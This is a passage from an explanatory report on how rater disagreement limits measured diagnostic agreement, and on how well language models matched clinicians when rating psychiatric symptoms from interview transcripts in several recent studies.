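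The table above contradicts that claim, because at every prevalence the perfect model has a higher kappa with a clinician than two clinicians have with each other. Two clinicians can disagree because either one is wrong, whereas a perfect model and a clinician disagree only when the clinician is wrong.

The size of the gap follows from the formula for kappa between two equally accurate raters with independent errors. Each label is 1 for yes or 0 for no, p is the share of people each rater labels yes, and J = Se + Sp − 1.

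1. The covariance between one rater's answers and the truth is π(1 − π)J.
2. The variance of the truth is π(1 − π), and the variance of the rater's answers is p(1 − p).
3. The correlation between the rater and the truth is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Its square is π(1 − π)J² / [p(1 − p)].
4. This is the same expression as the kappa between the two raters.

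The correlation between one rater and the truth is therefore √κ. Here κ is the intraclass kappa, which equals Cohen's when the two raters say yes equally often. The same result has long been known for numerical scores. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) note in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* that reliability was originally defined as the squared correlation between observed and true scores.

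In the DSM-5 field trials, the kappa between clinicians diagnosing major depression in adults was 0.28. If the clinicians' errors were independent, each clinician's diagnoses correlated with the truth at √0.28, or about 0.53. A perfect model's answers would match the truth, so they would correlate with a single clinician's diagnoses at about 0.53 too.

For an imperfect model with independent errors, the correlation with a clinician is the model's own correlation with the truth multiplied by √κ:

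| Model's correlation with the truth | Model's correlation with one clinician |
|---|---|
| 0.53 (as accurate as one clinician) | 0.28 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 0.53 |

A model that matches the clinicians' agreement of 0.28 is therefore about as good as one more clinician, and still far from the limit. The figures in the right-hand column are also kappas if the model flags as many people as the clinician diagnoses; otherwise kappa is a little lower. In the example of 1,000 people, the perfect model's correlation with the clinician is 0.56 but its kappa is 0.53, because it flags 100 people and the clinician diagnoses 170.

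### How a model can learn more than its teachers agree on

An imperfect model can exceed the supposed ceiling, even if it learned from the same unreliable people. Richie and colleagues demonstrated this with two simulated annotators. Each case had a single number, and the higher the number, the more likely an annotator was to say yes. Each annotator labeled half of the 1,000 training cases. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on these labels, tested it on 100 new cases that both annotators had labeled, and repeated the process 100 times.

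On average, the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. By the square-root rule, the limit for the model's kappa is 0.40, the square root of 0.16. The annotators' errors were random, so they largely cancelled out over 1,000 cases, and the model learned the rule behind the labels.

In further simulations, one annotator said yes more readily than the other. The model fell between the two, so it agreed with each of them more than they agreed with each other. This was also true when the annotators were more consistent, with kappas of 0.6 to 0.7.

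The model fell behind when it lacked information that the annotators used. In some simulations, the annotators relied on two numbers and the model was given only one. Even so, a model that always gave the same answer to the same case fell behind in only one of the 27 combinations of settings. That count depends on the settings Richie and colleagues chose, and a model in a psychiatric study may lack far more of the information that clinicians use. If the clinician saw the patient's face and read the medical record, a model given only the transcript could do worse than a second clinician would.

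The simulations also suggest why people believe that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on a model's score. When the annotators happened to agree more with each other, the model usually agreed more with them too. Low human agreement therefore predicts a low score but doesn't limit it. Richie and colleagues cite 20 real systems, described in six papers, that had already scored higher than the agreement between their annotators.

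Under certain assumptions, researchers can show that a model is more accurate than the people who labeled the data without knowing any of the true answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved two limits:

- The average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between annotators, provided that one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right.
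- The model's accuracy is at least its agreement with a combined label, such as a majority vote. This holds if, in cases where the combined label is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it gives the same wrong answer.

If the lowest accuracy the model could have is above the highest average accuracy the annotators could have, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Two of the clinicians in the example agree on 81% of people, so their average accuracy is at most 90%, and it is actually 89%. A perfect model would match the majority vote of three such clinicians for 96% of people, which is enough to show that it is more accurate than they are.

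When the disorder is rare, accuracy is weak evidence that a model is better than clinicians. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about 90% of these people, so it would also be more accurate than the clinicians. The condition for the model's minimum accuracy may not hold either, because a model can learn to make mistakes in the same cases as the people whose labels it learned from.

### What averaging several raters does

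Researchers can reduce random errors in the reference standard by asking several clinicians to rate each person and averaging the results. Kraemer proposed combining several unreliable diagnoses for this reason. The gain follows from a formula named after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who both published it in 1910. Let ρ be the reliability of a single rating, as measured by the ICC or kappa, so that 1 − ρ is the share of its variance due to error. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the real differences between people unchanged but divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is

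ρₖ = ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.28 and three raters, this is 0.84 / 1.56, or about 0.54. The next table shows the effect of adding raters. Its last two columns give the correlations of a perfect model and of a clinician outside the panel with the panel's average.

| Clinicians on the panel | Reliability of their average | Perfect model's correlation with the average | Another clinician's correlation with the average |
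|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

The formula applies to the average rating, meaning the share of the panel that says yes, and not to a majority vote. For three clinicians with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, at a prevalence of 10%, the majority vote has a correlation of 0.82 with the truth, compared with 0.76 for the average. The perfect model's measured sensitivity is 78% against that vote, compared with 47% against a single clinician.

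### Comparing a model with a consensus

Studies often report a model's agreement with a consensus label next to the agreement between two individual clinicians. This comparison unfairly favors the model because the consensus is a better reference than one clinician's label. In the table, a model exactly as accurate as one clinician would have a correlation of 0.39 with the average of three clinicians, while two individual clinicians have a correlation of only 0.28 with each other.

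We can't tell whether a model's agreement with a consensus is good without knowing how well a single clinician agrees with the same consensus. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make this point about majority votes in *ALTRA-TEST*, noting that individual people disagree with the majority too. They built a statistical test on this idea, and in many of the cases where a language model passed it, replacing one of the humans with the model increased agreement within the panel.

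Comparing a model with a clinician is misleading if the clinician contributed to the consensus. The ratings of one clinician on the three-person panel correlate at 0.72 with the panel's average, mostly because they make up a third of it. A perfect model's ratings would correlate at only 0.73. Researchers who compared the two would conclude that a perfect model was barely better than a clinician whose diagnoses correlate at 0.53 with the truth. They can avoid this by leaving out each clinician in turn and comparing both that clinician and the model with the average of the others.

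### When the model shares the clinicians' errors

All these results assume independent errors. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, note that different people's ratings of the same patients tend to be correlated. Subtil and colleagues explain that two diagnostic tests may be correlated because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. The same could happen with a model and a clinician who read the same transcript.

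To allow for this, Subtil and colleagues add a term to each formula. Let ξ be the covariance between the model's and the reference's answers among people with the disorder, and ε the covariance among people without it. Measured sensitivity changes by [πξ + (1 − π)ε] / q, and measured specificity by the same numerator divided by 1 − q. Both rise if the model and the clinician tend to make the same errors, and fall if they detect different kinds of patients.

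The effect can be larger than the difference between a mediocre model and a perfect one. The next table uses the earlier example with a prevalence of 10%. In the third row, the model repeats the clinician's answer for a random half of the people and judges the rest independently.

| Model | True sensitivity / specificity | Measured sensitivity / specificity | κ with the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
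| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 47% / 98% | 0.53 |
| As accurate as the clinician, independent errors | 80% / 90% | 43% / 88% | 0.31 |
| As accurate as the clinician, half its answers copied | 80% / 90% | 71% / 94% | 0.66 |
| Exact copy of the clinician | 80% / 90% | 100% / 100% | 1.00 |

A model that copies half of the clinician's answers scores well above the perfect model on sensitivity and kappa, although it is no more accurate than the clinician. In Foody's simulations, even a classifier no better than a coin toss achieved a fairly high Matthews correlation against an imperfect reference.

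A model trained on clinicians' labels can learn their habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that sorted EEGs into normal and abnormal. On TUAB, a set of recordings labeled by a single team, they exceeded the 82% to 88% agreement between experts reported in earlier studies. The paper attributes this partly to a model's ability to learn the judgment of one rater or team, and partly to how the recordings were selected. On a second set, where according to the paper the usual levels of agreement should apply, the models only approached the top of that range.

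Training on human labels can therefore remove experts' random errors but preserve the ones they make consistently. Xu and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which a model that learned to imitate experts' predictions was more accurate than the experts. But a model trained on New York psychiatrists' diagnoses from that period would have learned to diagnose schizophrenia too often, and comparing its diagnoses with theirs would not have revealed the error.

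Shared errors can also distort comparisons between two tools. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference usually had a limited effect on the difference between two tests' sensitivity or specificity. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not. That could easily happen if a study compared a self-report questionnaire with a model trained on clinicians' labels, and the same clinicians provided new labels as the reference.

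Asking an expert to review only the cases in which the model and the clinician disagree does not solve the problem, because the expert never sees the cases that both got wrong. If a flawless expert did this for the model that copied half its answers, the model's measured sensitivity would rise from 71% to 94% and its measured specificity from 94% to 95%, both further from the true values of 80% and 90%. Subtil and colleagues report that statisticians have strongly criticized this method and that the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate, although their own calculations favored it in some situations.

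### When clinicians share errors with each other

If clinicians tend to make the same mistakes, kappa and its square root both overstate their accuracy. The size of the overstatement depends partly on how researchers measured agreement. With the SCID, Chmielewski's group found an average kappa of 0.80 when two clinicians judged the same recorded interview and 0.47 when they held separate ones. The square roots are 0.89 and 0.69, which cannot both be the clinicians' accuracy. If a patient gives a misleading answer in a recorded interview, both clinicians hear it and may make the same mistake. The 0.89 is therefore closer to one clinician's correlation with what clinicians in general would conclude from that recording than to their accuracy.

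Vanbelle and colleagues argue that the true value behind a yes-or-no rating is best understood as the probability that a rater will say yes to a given person. Repeated ratings can reveal this probability, but they cannot show whether the person has the disorder.

Averaging has the same limitation. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that a large enough panel will be almost perfectly reliable, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that the panel members share. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had people without clinical training judge whether chatbot replies endorsed a user's view of events. Their majority vote detected only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

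### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

Statisticians have developed ways to estimate raters' accuracy when nobody knows the true answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for several raters who have each judged the same cases. It treats the truth as an unobserved, or latent, division of the people into classes, and works as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability that each person has the disorder, such as the share of raters who said yes.
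2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity from them.
3. Recalculate each person's probability, giving more weight to the raters who now seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The method needs at least as many independent figures as unknowns. Two raters who each say yes or no can produce four combinations of answers. The four shares must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. That is too few for the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Three raters can produce eight combinations, which give seven independent shares, exactly enough for the seven unknowns.

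Hui and Walter found another solution in 1980, which uses two tests in two populations. Each population provides three independent figures, making six in all. There are also six unknowns if the populations have different prevalences but each test is equally accurate in both. Equal accuracy is doubtful in psychiatry. In the DSM-5 field trials, for example, clinicians agreed on disruptive mood dysregulation disorder much better at a centre with mostly inpatients than at centres with mostly outpatients.

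With a third rating of each case, researchers can test assumptions behind kappa that they can't test with two. *The Meaning of Kappa* (Guggenmoos-Holzmann, 1996) used a related model that divides cases into those a rater always classifies the same way and those on which the rater guesses. The data came from a pathologist who had checked 70 prostate biopsies for cancer three times. Kappa was 0.79, but the model estimated that the pathologist was consistent on only 65% of the biopsies. Although that estimate was imprecise, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, the assumptions behind kappa fitted the data significantly worse than this model did.

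The standard versions of these methods assume that raters' errors are independent within each class, and they can fail badly when the errors are not. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, and that another 100 are not depressed but have a physical illness that makes them tired and sleepless. Three clinicians each diagnose depression in 80% of each group and in 2% of the remaining 800 people. Within each of these three groups, the clinicians' errors are independent.

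A latent-class model would find two groups, one of 200 people whom each clinician usually diagnoses and one of 800 whom they rarely diagnose. It would estimate the prevalence of depression at 20%, and the clinicians' sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 98%. The true prevalence is 10%, and the clinicians' true specificity is 89%. If researchers added a perfect screening model as a fourth rater, the method would estimate that model's sensitivity at 50%, because the screening model flags only half of the 200 people the method counts as depressed. The latent-class model would fit the data exactly with or without the fourth rater, so no test of fit could reveal the error.

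Researchers can add terms for correlated errors, but they often cannot tell from the data which terms are right. Subtil and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd's finding that models with different assumptions about these correlations can fit the data equally well yet give different estimates of accuracy. With three tests, allowing correlated errors between every pair, both among people with the disorder and among people without it, raises the number of unknowns from seven to 13, but the data still provide only seven independent figures.

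The missing information has to come from outside the data. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives an example from colorectal cancer screening, in which people took the same test twice. The researchers assumed that the test was equally accurate both times, that its errors were unrelated to those in the cancer records, and that everyone recorded as having cancer had it. The last assumption is reasonable for cancer, but it would be hard to defend for depression, where false positive diagnoses are common.

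## How closely have language models matched clinicians' ratings?

In the most detailed recent comparison, the best language models rated symptoms from interview transcripts about as accurately as the average early-career clinician. In another study, models did much worse at diagnosing people from interviews in which no one asked about symptoms. Studies differ in what the model reads, whose judgment is the reference standard, and whether a second clinician rates the same cases, so a high figure in one study can mean less than a lower figure in another.

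### Rating one symptom at a time

Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, had ten models and 108 clinicians rate the same three interviews. A trained actor improvised the part of a patient with depression, then one with mania and one with schizophrenia. The raters used the AMDP system, a list of 100 symptoms common in German-speaking psychiatry, and marked each symptom as absent, present or not assessable. The study worked as follows:

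1. Three senior psychiatrists who had contributed to the AMDP manual rated each video separately, then discussed it until they agreed on every symptom. They spent about three hours on each video, and their ratings became the reference standard.
2. Clinicians from three German hospitals watched one or more of the videos and had 15 minutes afterwards to finish their ratings. Most were doctors in specialist training, and half had three years' experience in psychiatry or less. Each video received between 39 and 53 sets of ratings.
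3. The models read a transcript of each interview three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.
4. The researchers tested each model both with and without the manual's definitions of the symptoms.

The table shows the share of symptoms on which each rater matched the experts. The models' figures are for the version with definitions.

| Rater | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia | Overall |
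|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ten models, average | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.1 scored higher than about 64% of the clinicians, whose individual results ranged from 0.36 to 0.89. It did not differ significantly from an average clinician on any of the three interviews. The p-value for mania was 0.03, but the threshold for significance was 0.017 because there were three tests.

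Even the small lead probably overstates how well the model did. Lenz and colleagues picked GPT-5.1 from ten models and several settings using the same three interviews on which they report its accuracy. This inflates the result, just as choosing a questionnaire's cut-off on the data used to test it would. They describe their figures as "exploratory upper bounds". With only three interviews, the study also can't show how the models would do with other patients.

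The study scored the model and the clinicians against the same expert panel, which included none of those clinicians, so the comparison is fair in that important respect. Two clinicians who watched the same video agreed on 65.4% of symptoms on average. Comparing GPT-5.1's 72% with that figure instead of the clinicians' 68% would have increased its lead from 4 points to nearly 7.

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (2026) compared three models with three psychiatrists who interviewed 101 people with cancer, most of them women with breast cancer. During each interview, the psychiatrist rated 39 items on psychiatric symptoms, physical symptoms and how much these interfered with daily life, each from 0 to 3. The models then rated the same items from the Korean transcript. The intraclass correlation (ICC) with the psychiatrists' ratings was 0.87 for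 GPT-4o, 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The psychiatrists gave 19% of the items a score of 2 or 3, which the study counts as clinically significant. GPT-4o identified 86% of these items and correctly rated 96% of the rest as below that threshold. The study does not report kappa for this split, but its counts imply about 0.80 for GPT-4o, 0.76 for Claude and 0.72 for Gemini.

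The psychiatrists had marked the moment in the recording when they rated each item, and the models received the matching excerpt along with the full transcript. An automated tool in a clinic would have to find the relevant passages itself. The agreement figures pool all 39 items, so if some symptoms are common in people with cancer and others are rare, a model could achieve part of this agreement by relying on how common each symptom is, without distinguishing between patients.

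*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) reported lower agreement. The data came from interviews designed to identify people at high risk of psychosis, who have mild forms of symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. Trained research assistants had rated 15 kinds of experience for severity and frequency on scales from 0 to 6. Eleven open-weight models, which researchers can download and run on their own computers, rated the same experiences from transcripts of the first 30 minutes of the interviews. The study used 678 transcripts from 373 people.

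The two largest models had ICCs with the interviewers of 0.74 and 0.77 for severity and 0.75 for frequency. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had a severity ICC of 0.86 for hearing things that others do not, but only 0.20 for erotomanic ideas, such as a false belief that a stranger is in love with you. Some of the 15 experiences were very rare in the sample, which tends to lower the ICC and may partly explain the weakest results.

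### Different mistakes and shared ones

The next table sorts the errors that GPT-5.1 and the clinicians made in Lenz and colleagues' study. It covers 300 ratings, one for each symptom in each interview, and uses the clinicians' most common rating as their answer.

| Experts' rating | Wrong answer | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessable | Absent or present | 44 | 33 |
| Absent | Present | 14 | 9 |
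| Present | Absent | 6 | 5 |
| Absent or present | Not assessable | 5 | 37 |
| Total | | 69 | 84 |

The clinicians often rated a symptom when the interview had not provided enough information to do so. GPT-5.1 did this somewhat less often, but it also marked as not assessable 37 symptoms that the experts had been able to rate, so it made more errors in total.

GPT-5.1 rated 72% of the symptoms correctly, which was better than the average clinician, but the most common rating among all the clinicians who had watched the video was right for 77%.

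GPT-5.1's errors overlap a good deal with the clinicians', although Lenz and colleagues describe the two sets as partly complementary. On 42 of the 300 ratings, more than 70% of the clinicians disagreed with the experts. GPT-5.1 was wrong on 30 of these 42 (71%), compared with 54 of the other 258 (21%). This overlap arose even though GPT-5.1 had not been trained on the clinicians' ratings. Some of these symptoms may be hard for anyone to judge. The three experts, who helped write the manual, may also apply its definitions more strictly than other people do.

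The researchers also simulated using the model to settle disputes. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same video and looked at the 35.5% of ratings on which the pair disagreed. They compared three ways of choosing the final answer:

| Method | Depression | Mania | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of the two clinicians at random | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Use a board-certified clinician's rating | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
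| Use GPT-5.1's rating | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Both alternatives were significantly better than random choice, but random choice is a weak baseline. When two clinicians disagree, at most one is right, so picking at random is right at most half the time. A better test would be whether GPT-5.1 settles disputes more accurately than a third early-career clinician. The comparison with board-certified clinicians is closer to that test, but only three of them had rated the schizophrenia video, and no more than nine had rated either of the other videos.

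In the other two studies, models more often exaggerated symptoms. The models in the psychosis study tended to give higher scores than the interviewers when the interviewers' scores were low. Two experts examined the 15 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B and the interviewers differed most:

- In eight cases, the model had treated an ordinary experience as a symptom. For example, a model might score someone's worry about being bullied as suspiciousness.
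- In four, the participant had mentioned a different symptom during that part of the interview, and the model had counted it.
- In two, the experts thought the model's score was correct for the transcript. The interviewer may have known something that was not in it.
- In one, the model had misunderstood the situation that the participant was describing.

In the Korean study, 70% of Claude's disagreements with the psychiatrists about clinical significance were overestimates, compared with 63% of Gemini's and 57% of GPT-4o's. Claude and Gemini found significantly more symptoms per patient than the psychiatrists did, while GPT-4o did not.

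A psychiatrist then reviewed all of these disagreements without knowing which model was involved. The psychiatrist judged the patient's words too ambiguous to settle 39% of GPT-4o's disagreements, 29% of Claude's and 33% of Gemini's. In most of the remaining errors, the models had applied the severity thresholds wrongly or misread indirect emotional cues. They confused the physical effects of cancer with psychiatric symptoms less often, in 7 to 12 cases each.

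The Korean review's three categories were ambiguous, overestimated by the model and underestimated by the model. It had no category for cases in which the model was right and the original psychiatrist was wrong, so it cannot show how many of the models' apparent errors were actually the psychiatrists' errors. In the psychosis study, experts could judge the model right and the original rating wrong, and they did so in two of 15 cases.

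Models can also give convincing reasons for a wrong score. The Korean researchers used three newer models to grade the written explanations. Claude's explanations quoted the most evidence and were the best organized, but GPT-4o's scores were closer to the psychiatrists'. In the psychosis study, about 3% of the summaries that the experts checked contained an invented detail that affected the score. Usually the invented detail was that a symptom caused distress or disrupted daily life, which the scoring guide mentioned but the participant had not.

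### What a transcript leaves out

In all three studies, the human raters used for comparison had seen the patient, in person or on video, but the models had only text. Lenz and colleagues identified nine AMDP symptoms that require observation, such as restlessness, odd mannerisms and blunted emotion. GPT-5.1 marked 17 of the 27 ratings for these symptoms across the three interviews as "not assessable". That was not the clinicians' most common rating for any of them.

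GPT-5.1 got all nine observed symptoms in the schizophrenia interview wrong. Leaving out observed symptoms raises its accuracy most for that interview, from 0.60 to 0.66, compared with gains of 5 percentage points for mania and 4 for depression.

Among the other 91 symptoms, GPT-5.1 still used "not assessable" for 19.4% of ratings, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians, so the lack of images does not fully explain the model's higher rate. But a transcript also lacks tone of voice, pauses and hesitation, which can affect how a listener understands an answer. No clinician rated the transcripts alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the missing information. Even with video, the clinicians were least accurate on the schizophrenia case.

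Lenz and colleagues thought that current models could not yet interpret video well enough for a psychiatric assessment. Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale have started to test this by comparing a model with psychiatrists, Bayushkina (2026) reports in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The model rated ten aspects of standardized patients' mental state from video recordings.

### From symptom scores to a diagnosis

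A screening tool has to turn its symptom scores into a yes or no. Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues used the scores to decide whether a person met the criteria for high risk at each of 556 visits. Because the transcripts covered only 30 minutes, the researchers also derived a second reference answer from only the parts of the interview the models had read.

Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an accuracy of 80%, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58%. These figures imply a kappa with the reference of about 0.55. They also imply that about 63% of the visits met the criteria, so a tool that flagged every visit would have had an accuracy of about 63%. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, nearly did that, flagging every visit that met the criteria and 95% of those that did not, for an accuracy of 65%.

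In the study, 79% of the visits that Llama 3.3 70B flagged met the criteria. That share would be lower if a service screened a group in which only 10% of people met them. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 471 of every 1,000 people, and only 93 of those flagged (about 20%) would meet the criteria. Specificity might also be lower in practice, because the study compared people at risk with healthy volunteers, whereas people who come to a clinic without being at risk of psychosis often have other disorders.

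Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, gave five models a harder task. The models read interviews in which 555 participants described the previous day and some of the best and worst events of their lives, including times when they felt supported or rejected. The interviewers did not ask about psychiatric symptoms. The models answered yes or no for each disorder, and the reference standard was the diagnoses that clinicians with master's degrees had made separately using the SCID.

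Accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. The next table compares it with the accuracy of giving everyone the same answer ("yes" for any disorder and "no" for the rest).

| Disorder | People diagnosed | Same answer for everyone | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 150 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Depression | 81 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| PTSD | 125 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
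| Any disorder | 286 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The 0.86 for depression is only 0.01 higher than the score from answering "no" all 555 times, which would identify no one with depression. For anxiety, no model scored as high as always answering "no" would have. The Matthews correlation, on which that strategy scores zero, ranged from only 0.16 to 0.38. It was 0.57 for Llama 3.3 70B in the psychosis study, where the interviewers had asked directly about the symptoms.

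Errors in the SCID diagnoses can explain only part of the low correlations. If two SCID interviews agree with a kappa of 0.74, the value cited earlier for depression, a perfect model's answers should correlate with one interviewer's diagnoses at about 0.86. With the average kappa of 0.47 that Chmielewski's group found for separate SCID interviews, the expected correlation would still be about 0.69. The best model's correlation was well below both values, which assume that errors in the two interviews are independent.

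A more likely explanation is that the interviews contained too little information. Someone can describe a firefighting career or a trip to Niagara Falls without revealing whether they sleep badly or have lost interest in things. Clinicians who read only these transcripts might have done no better than the models, but the study did not include this comparison.

The researchers also counted words related to symptoms, impairment, coping and support in GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations of its answers. Explanations for missed PTSD cases contained an average of 6.3 symptom words, compared with 4.7 for detected cases. Explanations for missed anxiety cases also contained more words about symptoms, coping and support than those for detected cases. The researchers suggest that the model identified symptoms but gave them less weight when the person seemed to be coping.

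That interpretation is uncertain because an explanation can mention a symptom to rule it out. In the paper's example of a "no" answer for depression, the model writes that there are no clear reports of low mood, loss of pleasure or hopelessness. If the word count included such phrases, explanations for "no" answers would appear full of symptoms. The researchers caution that a model's explanation does not show how it reached its answer.

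All five models were also more accurate about depression in men than in women. For GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy was 0.91 in men and 0.82 in women. If fewer of the men were depressed, the model would score higher on them because "no" was more often the right answer. Comparing sensitivity and specificity for each sex would show whether the model works better for men.

### When the model asks the questions

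Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, tested a system that conducts the interview itself, using a version of GPT-4. It first asks open questions and forms a hypothesis about which disorder the person might have. It then goes through the DSM-5 criteria for that disorder one by one. Finally, it estimates the likelihood of each of nine disorders and counts 50% or more as a diagnosis.

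The researchers recruited 303 people online, of whom 248 said that a clinician had diagnosed them with a mental disorder and 55 were healthy controls. These self-reported diagnoses were the reference standard, and no clinician assessed the participants for the study. The researchers could not rule out that some participants told the system their diagnosis, in which case the system only had to repeat it. Lund University notes that Sikström founded the company behind the system, Talk To Alba.

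The paper reports kappas of up to 0.90 between the system and the self-reported diagnoses, but these are inconsistent with the sensitivities and specificities it also reports. The last column of the table shows the kappas implied by those sensitivities and specificities.

| Disorder | People reporting it | Sensitivity / specificity | Reported κ | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 193 | 74% / 45% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
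| Generalized anxiety disorder | 186 | 63% / 39% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| PTSD | 98 | 75% / 72% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 32 | 89% / 88% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Autism | 31 | 90% / 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Rounding cannot explain the gap. With a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 88%, the system and the self-reports agree on about 88% of people. Kappa is lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect. Yet for seven of the nine disorders, the reported kappa is within about 0.01 of the raw agreement, so the paper may have reported raw agreement and labelled it kappa.

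The implied figures were moderate for autism and obsessive–compulsive disorder, but barely better than chance for generalized anxiety disorder. The researchers suggest that a person's main disorder may have dominated the interview, so that the system overlooked depression or anxiety that came with it. The DSM-5 researchers gave a similar explanation for clinicians' poor agreement on patients with several disorders. But overlooking disorders would lower sensitivity, and would not explain why specificity was even lower for depression and anxiety.

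Sikström and colleagues compared the system with standard questionnaires and concluded that it was at least as valid. The sensitivities and specificities support this for most disorders, but the questionnaires did unusually badly. The PHQ-9 identified 66% of the people who reported a depression diagnosis and ruled out depression in only 43% of the others. When Negeri and colleagues compared the PHQ-9 with semi-structured interviews, both figures were 85%.

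There are two likely reasons. Half of the people without a depression diagnosis had another disorder, which can also cause poor sleep, tiredness and low mood. A person whose depression is responding to treatment can also still report the diagnosis but score low on a questionnaire about the past two weeks. In addition, participants had filled in the questionnaires during an earlier study, not on the day of the interview. A clinician's interview on the same day would have been a much better standard for both methods.

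### Models, instructions and clinics

The choice of model makes a large difference. Larger models generally did better in the psychosis study, and in Lenz and colleagues' study, overall accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 across models given definitions. The newest models Lenz and colleagues tested date from late 2025, and the Korean study used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced them all and may well do better.

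Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues avoided commercial models partly because they would have had to send sensitive interviews to an outside company. Lenz and colleagues used actors because rules on patient data would have prevented them from sending transcripts of real interviews. Researchers can therefore find it easier to test the strongest models on simulated patients than on real ones.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Providing the AMDP definitions raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.72 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.63 to 0.61 on average across all ten models. In the psychosis study, adding example cases from a diagnostic manual did not improve the ratings, and models sometimes attributed a symptom from an example to the participant. The Korean researchers found in a pilot that one general scoring guide for all symptoms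 gave more consistent results than a separate guide for each.

Results also varied between clinics, as they had in the DSM-5 field trials. The psychosis interviews came from 19 sites in several countries. Llama 3.3 70B's sensitivity to individual symptoms was 38 percentage points lower in Hartford than in Melbourne, the largest site (95% confidence interval: 11 to 66 points). At the University of Pennsylvania, it was 29 points lower than in Melbourne (95% confidence interval: 9 to 48 points).

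The model was the same at every site, so the differences must come from the participants, the interviews or the reference ratings. An interviewer who asks fewer follow-up questions leaves less evidence in the transcript. Interviewers at one site may also score the same experience higher than those at another, and the model would then appear to miss symptoms at the first site. To separate these explanations, raters from one site would have to score transcripts from the others.

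### Measured and borrowed human figures

Only two of the five studies measured how well other clinicians did on the same cases.

| Study | Human comparison | Human result | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenz and colleagues | 108 clinicians who rated the same interviews | Accuracy 0.68 | Accuracy 0.72 |
| *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* | A second psychiatrist who rated 30 of the 101 cases | ICC 0.91 | ICC 0.87 |
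| Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues | Figures from other studies | ICC 0.79 to 0.88, and 0.97 | ICC 0.77 |
| Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues | None | – | Matthews correlation 0.38 |
| Sikström and colleagues | None | – | κ about 0.60 (implied) |

The Korean comparison is close to a fair test, but the two ICCs cover different sets of patients. Half of the psychiatrists' 30 cases were people with at least 12 clinically significant items, which tends to raise the ICC. For the 15 cases chosen without regard to severity, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.90, still above GPT-4o's 0.87. The researchers could have compared the models and psychiatrists on the same patients by also calculating the models' ICC on those 30 cases.

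Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues describe their models' ICCs as similar to those between trained raters, which were 0.79 to 0.88 in earlier studies of two older interviews for psychosis risk. The models' ICCs are slightly below that range. Trained raters had reached 0.97 on the interview the study used, but they were rating written training cases rather than real participants.

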